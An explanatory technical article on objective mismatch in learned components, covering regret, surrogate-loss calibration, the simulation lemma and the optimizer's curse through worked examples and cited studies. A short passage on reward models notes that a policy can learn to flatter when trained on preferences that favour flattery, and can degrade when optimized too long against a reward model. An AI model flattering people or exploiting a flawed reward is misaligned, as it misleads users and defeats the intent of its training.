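# Proxy objectives in learned components: how a training loss that differs from the downstream goal causes systematic failure

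## Components, surrogate losses and downstream goals

Many AI systems contain a learned component whose output feeds another component. A delivery company may use a neural network to forecast travel times and a route planner to pick the roads. A robot may use a network to predict how its arm will move and a controller to search those predictions for a good movement. Engineers usually train such a network on prediction error, which is easy to compute, but judge the whole system by other measures, such as hours on the road or the number of cups that reach the shelf unbroken. Lower prediction error often helps the system, but sometimes it has no effect, and sometimes it makes the system worse, in ways that control engineers began to study in the 1980s.

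A *component* is a learned part of a larger system whose output another part uses. Training the component minimizes a *surrogate loss*, or proxy objective, which is a measurable stand-in for the *downstream goal*. The downstream goal is what the designers want from the whole system, such as reward earned or cost saved. The *downstream optimizer* is the planner, solver or training procedure that uses the component's output to pick actions. For the delivery company, the forecaster is the component, the squared error of its forecasts is the surrogate loss, the route planner is the downstream optimizer, and short driving times are the downstream goal.

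*Regret* is how much worse the chosen decision is than the best available one, measured in the real world. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a survey of ways to train predictors for use inside optimization problems, write it as

$$\text{Regret} = f(x^*(\hat{c}), c) - f(x^*(c), c)$$

Here $c$ stands for the true quantities (the real travel times), $\hat{c}$ for the component's predictions, $x^*(\cdot)$ for the decision the optimizer makes from a given input, and $f$ for the resulting cost. Both costs use the true $c$, so the predictions matter only through the decision they lead to.

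### Two routes

Suppose a driver can take Route A, which takes 20 minutes, or Route B, which takes 22. Two predictors estimate these times, and the planner picks the route with the lower estimate.

| | Route A | Route B | Mean squared error | Route chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True time | 20 | 22 | | | |
| Predictor 1 | 23 | 21 | 5 | B | 2 minutes |
| Predictor 2 | 30 | 32 | 100 | A | 0 |

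Predictor 1 is off by 3 minutes on Route A and 1 minute on Route B, so its mean squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Predictor 2 is off by 10 minutes on both routes, so its mean squared error is 100. Predictor 1 is twenty times better by the surrogate loss, but only Predictor 1 leads the driver to choose the slower route.

The planner only compares the two estimates, so an error that both routes share cancels out. The order flips only when the predictor overestimates Route A by at least 2 minutes more than it overestimates Route B. The smallest mean squared error at which this can happen is 1, when both estimates are about 21. Any predictor that scores below 1 therefore picks the right road, while one that scores above 1 may or may not. Which predictor is better depends on the use, since a customer who wants to know when the van will arrive should prefer Predictor 1.

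High overall accuracy does not remove this problem. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) proves that R², a common accuracy score that equals 1 for perfect predictions, can be arbitrarily close to 1 even when the model leads to the worst possible choice. For example, if half of 1,000 candidate designs are worth 1 and half are worth 0, a model that values 999 of them exactly but values one worthless design at 1.1 has an R² of about 0.995. An optimizer that selects the design with the highest predicted value will pick that worthless one. The same theorem covers the opposite case, in which R² is arbitrarily negative and the choice is perfect.

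*Objective mismatch* occurs when the surrogate loss and the downstream goal rank components differently, as they do for the two predictors. In practice it is usually a matter of degree. *ActTime* (2026), a benchmark for models of how time series respond to actions, ranks methods once by how well they predict and once by how well they capture the effect of an intervention. Across four domains the two rankings had a correlation of 0.763, but 17.8% of the pairs of methods switched order. On such a benchmark, choosing a model by its prediction score will usually work but will sometimes select the wrong one.

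### Why designers use surrogates anyway

Measuring the downstream goal takes a lot of work. An engineer can score a robot's model by prediction error using only a log of past movements. To score it by the goal, the engineer has to plan with the model, run the plan on the real machine and measure the result, and repeat this for every candidate model. Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning with Misspecified Model Classes* that collecting large data sets on real systems can be expensive, dangerous or even impossible.

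The goal may also give no usable gradient. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the loss, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. If Predictor 1's estimate for Route A falls from 23 to 22, the planner still takes Route B and regret is still 2 minutes. Regret changes only when the estimate drops below 21, where it jumps to zero. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, so it gives gradient descent no direction in which to move the parameters. Squared error, by contrast, slopes toward the true value from every wrong estimate. Mandi and colleagues treat the lack of a usable gradient as a central difficulty in training on decisions, particularly when the options are discrete.

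Designers sometimes train a component without knowing its downstream use. *Identification for Control* (Gevers, 2005) describes a circular version of this problem in control engineering. The right way to fit a model depends on the controller that will use it, but engineers compute that controller from the model.

Training a component for accuracy can also make it reusable. System identification is the branch of control engineering that fits models of machines from data. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) describes its traditional aim as one accurate global model that engineers can apply to any task. This aim relies on the strong assumption of practically unlimited data covering every situation the machine could meet. Reuse is still attractive, because a travel-time forecaster trained for accuracy can serve a route planner now and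 a customer-service desk later, and its makers can test it without either.

Components that are tested separately can each pass and still fail when combined. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of automated vehicles, where one team typically develops the module that forecasts traffic movements and another develops the vehicle's controller.

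### Terms from reinforcement learning

Much of the research on objective mismatch comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act by trial and error. This section introduces the vocabulary with a standard test problem, the cart-pole, in which the system moves a cart along a track to keep a pole hinged on top of it upright.

The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed. An *action* is what the system can do, here a push to the left or right. The *reward* is a number that scores each moment. In Joseph and colleagues' version, it is 1 when the pole stands straight and shrinks to 0 at a tilt of 12 degrees, where the attempt ends. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions, such as "push toward the side the pole leans to". The *return* is the sum of rewards over an attempt. Researchers often discount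 later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 for each step of delay.

The *value function* gives the expected future reward from a state under a given policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ \pi\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. Value and reward can come apart. A pole that stands upright but is swinging fast earns full reward at that instant, and its value is low because it is about to fall.

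A *dynamics model* is a component that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Engineers usually fit it to recorded steps by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded next states most probable. *Planning* means using such a model to find good actions. *Learning Dynamics Model in Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating the Long Term Future* (2019) uses a common method in which the planner generates many candidate sequences of actions, runs each through the model, adds up the predicted rewards and keeps the sequence with the highest total.

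Reinforcement learning that relies on a learned dynamics model is *model-based*. It repeatedly collects experience, updates the model and updates the policy. *Model-free* methods learn the policy or value function directly from experience, without a dynamics model, and usually need more experience. In a model-based system, the dynamics model is the component, and the surrogate loss is its likelihood score, which does not take reward into account. The downstream optimizer is the planner, or the procedure that trains the policy inside the model, and the downstream goal is the return in the real environment.

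### Where the idea comes from

Control engineers recognized this problem well before machine learning researchers did. According to Gevers, until the late 1980s they usually fitted the best model they could and then designed a controller as if the model were the real system. This would do no harm if the model were exact, because an exact model is the best one for every purpose. But real models are approximate, and Gevers argues that engineers should shape a model's errors so that they fall where the intended use can tolerate them.

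In his example, the real system's output levels off at 1 when its input is held at 1 (in the notation of control theory, the system is $1/(s+1)$). The model is $1/s$, and its output grows forever under the same input, so it is a very poor description of the system without feedback. A feedback controller that corrects the output in proportion to the error, with a large gain $K$, turns the system into $K/(s+1+K)$ and the model into $K/(s+K)$. With $K = 100$, the system settles at about 99% of the target and the model at 100%, at almost the same speed. An engineer who plans to use such a controller can therefore design it well from this model.

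This line of work became known as "identification for control" and grew quickly in the 1990s; Gevers reports an estimate of some 1,500 papers between 1991 and 2003. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, graded a fitted model by the difference between the system's output under the ideal controller and its output under the controller computed from the model. For one standard type of control problem, this measure equals the performance lost, or regret. They proved that, given enough data, engineers do better if they fit a rough model, build a preliminary controller from it, and collect the rest of the data while that controller is running. The proof assumes that the true system lies within the class of models, so the only errors come from noise, but even then the best data to fit depend on what the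 model is for.

*Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion* (Bengio, 1998; first published in 1997) gave an early statement of the problem in machine learning. It considered a network that predicts stock returns and a trading module that turns the predictions into purchases. If the network alone is trained until its squared error reaches a minimum, the slope of that error with respect to the network's parameters is zero. The slope of profit generally isn't, so some small change in the parameters would raise profit on the training data unless the two optima happened to coincide.

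Bengio compared training on squared error with training directly on profit, using 35 Canadian stocks. While squared error fell steadily during training, profits sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Over a six-year test period, buying and holding all the stocks returned 6.8% a year, the network trained on squared error returned 9.7%, and the system trained directly on profit returned 14.2%. Training on profit also tuned nine parameters of the trading rule, which may account for part of the gain.

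Results were less encouraging in a later study, *Cost Functions and Model Combination for VaR-based Asset Allocation using Neural Networks* (Chapados and Bengio, 2002), which compared networks that forecast returns with networks that chose the portfolio directly, on 14 sectors of the Toronto exchange. Averaged over all training settings, the forecasting networks did significantly better. Within a narrower range of settings, one kind of direct network did better. Chapados and Bengio declined to call either approach superior and observed that the direct approach was far more sensitive to its settings. Training on the real goal removes the mismatch but can make learning harder.

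In reinforcement learning, the problem came up in work on *misspecified* models. A class of models is misspecified if it does not contain the true relationship, so some error remains however the model is trained. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that existing performance guarantees assumed the real system was in the class, and offers a method that does not need that assumption, provided some model in the class still fits the training data closely. In 2013 Joseph and colleagues measured how much performance can suffer when engineers choose a model from a misspecified class by its prediction error. Their hardest test used a real cart-pole with its pole standing in a channel of flowing water. They modeled it with the ordinary cart-pole equations, which leave out the water's complicated motion, and had about 45 minutes of recorded data. When they chose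 the model's parameters by maximum likelihood, the resulting controller kept the pole up for less than a second on average. They then used the same equations and data to search for the parameters whose controller had the highest estimated return, and that controller kept the pole up for the full ten seconds in all ten trials.

Lambert and colleagues coined the term "objective mismatch" in 2020 for the gap between a dynamics model's likelihood and the reward it leads to. Researchers have since extended it to other components. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) applies it to simulated people in robot training, which developers tend to grade by how closely they resemble real people rather than by what the robot learns from them. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of world models, the large dynamics models that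 generate video of what a robot would see, because researchers often rank them by the video's visual quality.

### Two problems that look similar

Generalization error is the gap between a component's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. A forecaster that has memorized last year's traffic will do badly this year, and the usual remedy is more data. Objective mismatch can persist even with more data. Joseph and colleagues stress that, when the model class is misspecified, even unlimited data and computation do not guarantee that the model with the lowest prediction error yields the best policy. Bengio's results also suggest that mismatch is distinct from generalization error, because the two training objectives gave different returns even on the training data. There, the network trained on squared error beat the buy-and-hold portfolio by 8.9 percentage points a year, and the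 system trained on profit beat it by 19.9. When data is scarce, both problems may contribute to a poor decision.

The other problem is a downstream goal that is itself badly specified. Suppose the delivery company cares about fuel but has set its planner to minimize minutes. A perfect forecaster would reduce regret, measured in minutes, to zero, but the vans would still burn too much fuel, and no change to the forecaster's loss would fix that.

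Reward models can fail on either side of this border. Developers train a *reward model* on human or AI preferences to score outputs, then train a policy to maximize those scores. The reward model may predict most preferences well but misjudge the outputs that the policy comes to favor, which is objective mismatch. But if the people who supplied the preferences liked flattery better than accuracy, a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly will teach the policy to flatter, and the fault lies in the goal.

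## When minimizing the surrogate also achieves the goal

Training a component on a surrogate loss is safe when four conditions hold together:

- The surrogate is *calibrated*: given a function class that contains the right answer, whatever minimizes the surrogate also minimizes the loss that the designers care about.
- The function class does contain the right answer, so training can reach it.
- The training data cover the situations that the downstream optimizer will reach.
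- There is enough data for the average loss on the training set to lie close to the average loss in use.

Each condition removes one source of error. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) distinguishes three such sources in classification: a finite sample, a limited class of functions, and the use of a surrogate in place of the real loss. Coverage becomes a separate concern when the component's output affects which situations arise next, as in reinforcement learning.

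### Calibration in classification

A classifier sorts inputs into two classes, such as patients who will benefit from a drug (label $y = +1$) and patients who won't ($y = -1$). It computes a score $f(x)$ from the patient's data $x$ and predicts the score's sign. The downstream goal is a low error rate, which, like regret, has no usable gradient. Designers therefore train on a function of the *margin* $m = y f(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right and large when the score is also far from zero. Two common choices are

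$$\text{logistic loss: } \log(1 + e^{-m}) \qquad\qquad \text{hinge loss: } \max(0,\, 1 - m)$$

Suppose that 70% of patients with a certain test result benefit. Predicting +1 for these patients then gives the fewest errors. The expected hinge loss is 1.4 at a score of −1, 1 at 0, and 0.6 at 1, where it is lowest. The expected logistic loss is lowest at a score of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Both scores are positive, so minimizing either loss leads to the right prediction. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss *classification-calibrated* if, for every probability except one half, forcing the score to have the wrong sign raises the lowest achievable expected loss.

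They prove that a convex loss, one whose graph never bends downward, is calibrated if and only if it has a slope at margin zero and that slope is negative. Their example of a loss that fails this test equals $e^{-m}$ for positive margins and $e^{-2m}$ for the rest. It always falls as the margin grows, but it has a kink at zero, so it has no single slope there. Whenever the probability of benefit lies between 1/3 and 2/3, the score that minimizes this loss is zero. Perfect training would therefore give the same score to patients with a 40% chance of benefit and patients with a 60% chance.

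Calibration concerns perfect minimization, which training never quite achieves. The main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues also covers imperfect minimizers:

$$\psi\big(R(f) - R^*\big) \le R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*$$

$R(f)$ is the classifier's error rate, and $R^*$ is the lowest error rate any function can reach. $R_\phi(f)$ and $R_\phi^*$ are the classifier's expected surrogate loss and the lowest value any function can reach. The function $\psi$ depends on the surrogate. If the surrogate is calibrated, $\psi$ is zero only at zero, so driving the expected surrogate loss to its minimum also minimizes the error rate.

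Before the surrogate loss reaches its minimum, the strength of the theorem's guarantee depends heavily on which surrogate is used. For hinge loss $\psi(\theta) = \theta$, so a classifier within 0.01 of the minimum hinge loss has an error rate within 1 percentage point of the best. For logistic loss $\psi(\theta)$ is close to $\theta^2/2$, so being within 0.01 of the minimum only guarantees an error rate within about 14 points of the best. To guarantee 1 point, the logistic loss must be within 0.00005 of its minimum. These are worst cases, but Bartlett and colleagues show that they can occur by constructing, for any excess error, a data distribution that comes as close as desired to the bound. The guarantee improves if few inputs have near-even odds of belonging to either class.

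The usual smooth losses share the square root found in the logistic case. Hinge loss avoids it, but its kink slows gradient methods. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) builds losses with neither drawback by joining a straight line, for margins between −1 and 1, to a smooth tail. On a standard image dataset with deliberately corrupted labels, one such loss did 2.6% better than cross-entropy, the many-class form of logistic loss.

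Training on a finite sample adds a separate error. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the largest difference, over all functions in the class, between the average loss on $n$ training examples and the true average loss. The sample loss may be too low by up to $\varepsilon_n$ for the function that does best on the sample, and too high by up to $\varepsilon_n$ for the truly best function. The true loss of the function chosen by training therefore exceeds the best in the class by at most $2\varepsilon_n$. This bound generally shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. At that rate, halving it takes four times the data, and because of the square root in the logistic bound, halving the guaranteed excess error takes sixteen times. Bartlett and colleagues obtain faster rates under favorable conditions, which again include having few inputs with near-even odds.

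Surrogates outside classification must be checked separately. For example, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) found in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that popular losses for training dynamics models on predicted values are uncalibrated when the model's predictions are random draws.

### Restricted function classes

The theorem compares a classifier with the best of all possible functions, where the score for each input can be set separately. Minimizing a calibrated loss then gives the best prediction for every input. In a real model, changing one parameter changes the scores of many inputs, so training has to trade errors on some inputs for errors on others. The surrogate may weight those errors differently from the error rate.

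Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients belong to group A, where 80% benefit from the drug, and the other 80 belong to group B, where 40% do. The best rule treats only group A and makes 36 mistakes per 100 patients. Now suppose that a regulation requires the same decision for both groups, although the scores behind it may differ in size. Two rules remain:

| Rule | Mistakes per 100 patients | Lowest total logistic loss | Lowest total hinge loss |
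|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 52 | 65.5 | 88 |
| Treat no one | 48 | 67.7 | 84 |

Treating no one is the better of the two rules, but perfect training on logistic loss leads to treating everyone. A correct decision instead of a wrong one saves 0.6 expected mistakes per patient in group A and 0.2 in group B, a ratio of 3. Group B has four times as many patients, so its total savings are larger, and treating no one is the better rule. The corresponding savings in logistic loss are 0.193 and 0.020 per patient, a ratio of nearly 10, so group A's total is larger and training favors treating everyone. With hinge loss the savings are exactly 0.6 and 0.2, so it ranks the rules correctly.

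Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov prove in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (2021) that this pattern is general. When a constraint limits only the decisions, hinge loss is the only surrogate, up to scaling, that is guaranteed to find the best permitted rule. If the constraint also limits the shape of the score function, for example by requiring it to be linear, even hinge loss can lead to a worse rule than the best permitted one. They note that constraints imposed for fairness or interpretability are unrelated to the true relationship in the data, so designers have little reason to expect the best classifier to satisfy them.

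A newer line of theory gives guarantees for the class that designers actually use. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, derived such bounds for linear models and for neural networks with one hidden layer, among others. Mohri and Zhong write the general form as

$$E_{\text{tar}}(h) - E^*_{\text{tar}}(H) + M_{\text{tar}}(H) \;\le\; \Gamma\big(E_{\text{sur}}(h) - E^*_{\text{sur}}(H) + M_{\text{sur}}(H)\big)$$

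Here $H$ is the class, $h$ the trained function, $E(h)$ its average loss and $E^*(H)$ the lowest average loss in the class. The subscripts show whether the loss is the target loss, here the error rate, or the surrogate. $\Gamma$ is an increasing function with $\Gamma(0) = 0$; for logistic loss, $\Gamma(t)$ is close to $\sqrt{2t}$ when $t$ is small. The new term $M(H)$, the *minimizability gap*, is the difference between the lowest average loss in the class and the average loss if the best function in the class could be chosen separately for each input.

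In the drug example, perfect training on logistic loss makes $E_{\text{sur}}(h)$ equal to $E^*_{\text{sur}}(H)$, but the gap $M_{\text{sur}}(H)$ is still about 0.016 per patient, so the right-hand side is about 0.18. The gap for the error rate is 0.48 − 0.36 = 0.12. Under the bound, the trained rule can therefore make up to 6 more mistakes per 100 patients than the best permitted rule, and it actually makes 4 more. More data or better optimization would not lower this limit, because it comes from the class of permitted rules.

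Some problems have no useful bound of this kind. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) shows that, for most model classes in use, common convex surrogates have no such bound when an adversary can slightly alter the inputs. *H-Consistency Bounds for Pairwise Misranking Loss Surrogates* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion for learning to rank items by score, including with linear models.

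### The simulation lemma

A classifier's prediction for one patient does not change who walks in next. A dynamics model does have such an effect, because the planner uses it to choose actions, and the actions determine which states the system visits. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the resulting error in predicted return. Wei and colleagues cite it as the justification for fitting dynamics models by maximum likelihood, and give it in a form due to Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*:

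$$\left|J_{\hat{M}}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)\right| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\hat{M}}} + \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi}$$

- $M$ is the real dynamics and $\hat{M}$ the learned model. $J_M(\pi)$ and $J_{\hat{M}}(\pi)$ are the expected returns of the policy $\pi$ in each, so the left-hand side is the error in the predicted return.
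- $R_{\max}$ is the largest size of a reward, positive or negative, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of future steps that matter, and it enters squared.
- $\varepsilon_{\hat{M}}$ is the model error. It is the average KL divergence between the real and predicted distributions of the next state. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The average runs over the states and actions that occur under $\pi_b$, the policy that collected the data.
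- $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the policy change, the largest KL divergence in any state between the actions of $\pi$ and those of $\pi_b$.

Maximum-likelihood training lowers the model error only on states that $\pi_b$ visits. If a cautious controller recorded the cart-pole data, the model may be very accurate near upright but useless at steep tilts, and $\varepsilon_{\hat{M}}$ will still be small. The second term accounts for policies that leave the recorded region. Keeping it small requires staying close to the old policy, which, as Wei and colleagues observe, conflicts with the usual aim of improving on that policy quickly.

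Now take a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, a model error of 0.01 and no policy change. A KL divergence of 0.01 is small, about the error of a model that gives a fair coin a 57% chance of heads. The bound is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2} \times 0.99 \times 1}{0.01^2} \times \sqrt{0.01} \approx 1{,}400$$

Returns in this setting lie between −100 and 100, so two returns can never differ by more than 200. The bound is true but uninformative here. A policy change of 0.01 would add another 2,800 to it.

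In the proof, a KL divergence of 0.01 means the model misplaces at most about 7% of the probability at each step. Misplaced probability can end up in a state where every later reward is wrong, which produces an error of up to 200. Over roughly 100 steps, 7% of 200 per step adds up to 1,400.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) identifies the flaw in this sum: it adds another 7% of misplaced probability at every step, so the total exceeds 100% after 15 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability that is still in the right place, which after $t$ steps is at least $0.93^t$ if the model misplaces at most 7% in every state. Their bound is about 175 in this example, and they prove that no tighter one exists for errors measured this way, so even the best possible bound rules out very little.

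Large errors of this kind can occur. Lobel and Parr's proof uses a system that stays in one rewarding state forever and a model that predicts a small chance of leaving it. With the present numbers, the system earns 1 at every step, and the model predicts a 1% chance per step of moving permanently to a state that earns −1. The model error is 0.01, the policy has not changed, and the data cover every state the system visits. The real return is 100, but the predicted return is about 1. A planner that also had a safe option worth 50, and predicted its return correctly, would choose that option and lose half the return.

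### How accurate the model has to be

Lobel and Parr also show how such bounds limit regret. The planner may overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the best one, so its regret is at most twice the largest error in predicted return. Zero error therefore guarantees zero regret, and a tiny error guarantees a small regret. But a planner can choose well without accurate predictions, since the predictor that overestimated both routes by 10 minutes still led to the faster one.

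In the example with a discount of 0.99, halving the model error from 0.01 to 0.005 lowers the bound of Xu and colleagues from 1,400 to 990, which still exceeds the largest possible difference of 200. The bound falls below 200 only when the model error has shrunk fifty-fold, to about 0.0002. Guaranteeing a predicted return within 10 of the real one requires a model error of about 0.0000005, which a misspecified model may not reach with any amount of data. The bound is tighter for shorter horizons. At a discount of 0.9, the original error of 0.01 gives a bound of 12.7, below the largest possible difference of 20.

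Xu and colleagues proved that a different surrogate can also improve the guarantee. If training matches the whole distribution of states, actions and next states that the system produces over time, the model-error term grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square. The policy-change term still grows with the square of the horizon. In tests on three simulated robots, models trained this way predicted returns more accurately than models trained on single steps.

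None of these bounds can be used to rank two moderately accurate models. If a model's prediction error is halved from 0.01 to 0.005, the lemma still allows the new model to produce a worse policy than the old one. *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) attributes part of this looseness to the likelihood, which penalizes errors in quantities that don't affect future reward as heavily as errors in quantities that determine it.

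## How small surrogate errors become systematic failures

The simulation lemma allows an accurate model to produce a bad policy, but it does not identify the causes. There are four main ones. A component can use its capacity on quantities irrelevant to the decision. Its errors can fall where mistakes do a lot of harm. The downstream optimizer can select an option because the component overestimates its value. And the component can receive inputs unlike its training data once the system acts on the component's output.

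### Misallocated capacity

Suppose a component observes two independent quantities, $u$ and $v$, each with mean zero, but can pass only one of them to the planner. The variance of $u$ is 100, and $u$ has no bearing on the decision. The variance of $v$ is 1, and its sign determines which of two actions is right. The surrogate loss is the total squared error in reconstructing both quantities from the one passed on.

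| Passed on | Error in $u$ | Error in $v$ | Total loss | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| $v$ | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Training on squared error keeps $u$. The component then captures 99% of the total variance, and the planner's decision is a coin flip.

More data will not help, because $u$ will still vary more than $v$. A larger component will help, because with room for two numbers it would pass on both, and every decision would be right. But real inputs such as images have thousands of dimensions, and a component may need room for most of them before it keeps the useful ones.

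In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) ranked the directions of variation in TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs, by how much of the pixel variance each one explains. A classifier that saw only the top directions, which together explain 90% of the variance, reached 45% accuracy, while one that saw only the bottom directions, which together explain 20%, reached 55%. They also calculated how large a compressed code must be before reconstruction and classification need the same features. For images without backgrounds, a code with a fifth of the input's dimensions was enough. For TinyImagenet, the agreement rose only in proportion to the code's size and became complete only when the code was as large as the image.

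The same study found that networks trained to reconstruct images learn the high-variance directions first and the useful ones last, so longer training also helps. Reconstruction error is a poor measure of how well a network has learned the useful directions. On a ten-class task, networks with the same reconstruction error ranged from 50% to almost 90% in accuracy.

Dynamics models that learn from video have the same weakness. Dreamer, a model-based method, compresses each frame into a compact state and trains that state partly on how well it reconstructs the frame. Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, compared Dreamer with an otherwise identical version that learns to tell the true future frame from other frames instead of reconstructing it. On three simulated robot tasks with plain backgrounds, the two scored similarly. With natural video playing behind the robots, the background dominated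 Dreamer's reconstruction loss and Dreamer made little progress, while the other version did much better on every task. The tests were small, with three runs per setting. A third method, which also avoids reconstruction, failed along with Dreamer, so avoiding reconstruction is not sufficient.

Clutter hurts performance, and *TaskSense* (2026) notes that performance also suffers when the relevant objects fill only a small part of the image. A ball that covers 16 pixels of a 64-by-64 frame makes up 0.4% of the picture, so a model can erase it with almost no increase in average error. Methods without reconstruction ignore the noise, but *StarWM* (2026) notes that they can also lose important information about the environment.

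An engineer can detect misallocated capacity by measuring the error on the decision-relevant quantity separately. In the example, the total loss is 1 out of a possible 101, which looks excellent, but the error in $v$ is as large as the variance of $v$, so the component's output contains no information about $v$.

### Unequal consequences

A component that can represent every relevant quantity can still make its errors where they matter most. Suppose a robot carries cups to a shelf. Of every 100 movements, 95 are in open air, where a miss of a few centimeters does no harm because the controller corrects it. The other 5 end at the edge of the shelf, where the robot drops the cup if it misses by more than 1 cm.

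| | Error in open air | Error at the edge | Mean squared error | Cups broken per 100 movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 cm | 2 cm | 0.44 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 1 cm | 0.5 cm | 0.96 | 0 |

Model 1's loss is less than half of Model 2's, but the robot breaks all the cups when it uses Model 1. If further training removed all of Model 1's open-air errors, its loss would fall from 0.44 to 0.20, but the robot would still break 5 cups.

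Some surrogate errors do no harm downstream. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) simulated the choice of when to replace a wearing engine, fitting 1,600 models to between 25 and 5,000 observations of each combination of state and action. The value that the models predicted for the best policy was off by an average of 0.50 with 25 observations and 0.04 with 5,000. But all 1,600 models led to the best policy, so regret was zero even with the least data.

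Listing the errors by situation, along with how much an error matters in each, reveals the problem that an average hides. Whether more data helps depends on the function class. If the class contains the true relationship, more data shrinks the errors everywhere, though slowly at the edge, because collecting 1,000 examples there takes 20,000 movements. If it doesn't, the fitted model is a compromise between situations, and the common ones have the most influence on the fit however much data there is. A larger model helps if it can fit the edge without losing accuracy elsewhere.

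### Selection by the downstream optimizer

The optimizer also affects which errors matter, because it selects which of the component's predictions the system acts on. Suppose several options are all truly worth 0, and the component estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the optimizer picks the option with the highest estimate, which is the one with the most positive error.

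| Number of options | Average overestimate of the chosen option |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. It weakens when the options' true values differ, because the choice then depends more on those values and less on estimation error. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that with three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the optimizer picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the figures are 0.21 and 92%.

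An overestimate causes regret only if it leads the optimizer to choose an option worse than the best one available. If all the options are worth 0, the optimizer loses nothing by choosing any of them, although anyone who relied on the estimate will be disappointed. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies how to choose among options after a randomized experiment, treats the overestimate and the regret as separate targets and shows that the best correction depends on which one the decision-maker cares about.

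Regret appears when the component estimates some options more accurately than others. Suppose the example also includes a safe option worth 1, whose value the component estimates exactly. With one uncertain option worth 0, the optimizer makes the wrong choice 16% of the time. With ten such options it does so 82% of the time, and with a hundred practically always, so a more thorough search makes the outcome worse. Something similar happens when a policy trains for too long against a reward model.

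If the errors are pure noise, more data reduces the overestimate. A hundred times as much data cuts the errors to a tenth, and the overestimate with 100 options drops from 2.5 to 0.25. But the errors may instead come from the function class, and more data won't remove those. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example that can be restated in terms of a drug dose between 0 and 1. The benefit rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the dose goes up to 0.99, then falls sharply back to 0 at the full dose. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data from randomly assigned doses, has a slope of 0.995 and a mean squared error of only 0.003. Its highest point is at the full dose, where it predicts a benefit of 0.995 but the patient gets none. A dose of 0.99 would have given the full benefit of 1. Moving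 the peak closer to the full dose can make the squared error arbitrarily small, but the chosen dose still gives no benefit.

A richer function class that allowed the line to bend would fix this example, but rich classes need *regularization*, a penalty that shrinks a model's coefficients to keep it from fitting noise. Bastani and colleagues show that regularization can cause the same failure even when the class contains the true function. In their example, an agency can send refugees to city A or city B. A person's prospects depend on a personal characteristic $x$ and not on the city, but nearly everyone in the data went to B. The data therefore barely reveal whether $x$ matters everywhere or only in B, and regularization splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The fitted model predicts outcomes in B well but wrongly predicts that people with low values of $x$ would do better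 in A. A second model fitted to fresh data splits the effect the same way, so an independent check using that model would wrongly confirm the predicted gain from sending these people to A.

To see how large such false gains can be, they simulated a resettlement program with 43 locations in which no assignment could do better than a random one. Estimates from predictive models still showed employment gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range that published studies of real programs had estimated with this kind of method. (There may still be real gains. After seeing the critique, one of the teams behind those studies established an improvement using estimates that do not depend on a predictive model.) Measuring improvement with a model is common. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that fitted a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement, 53 measured that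 improvement with a model, and 35 of those used the same model they had optimized against.

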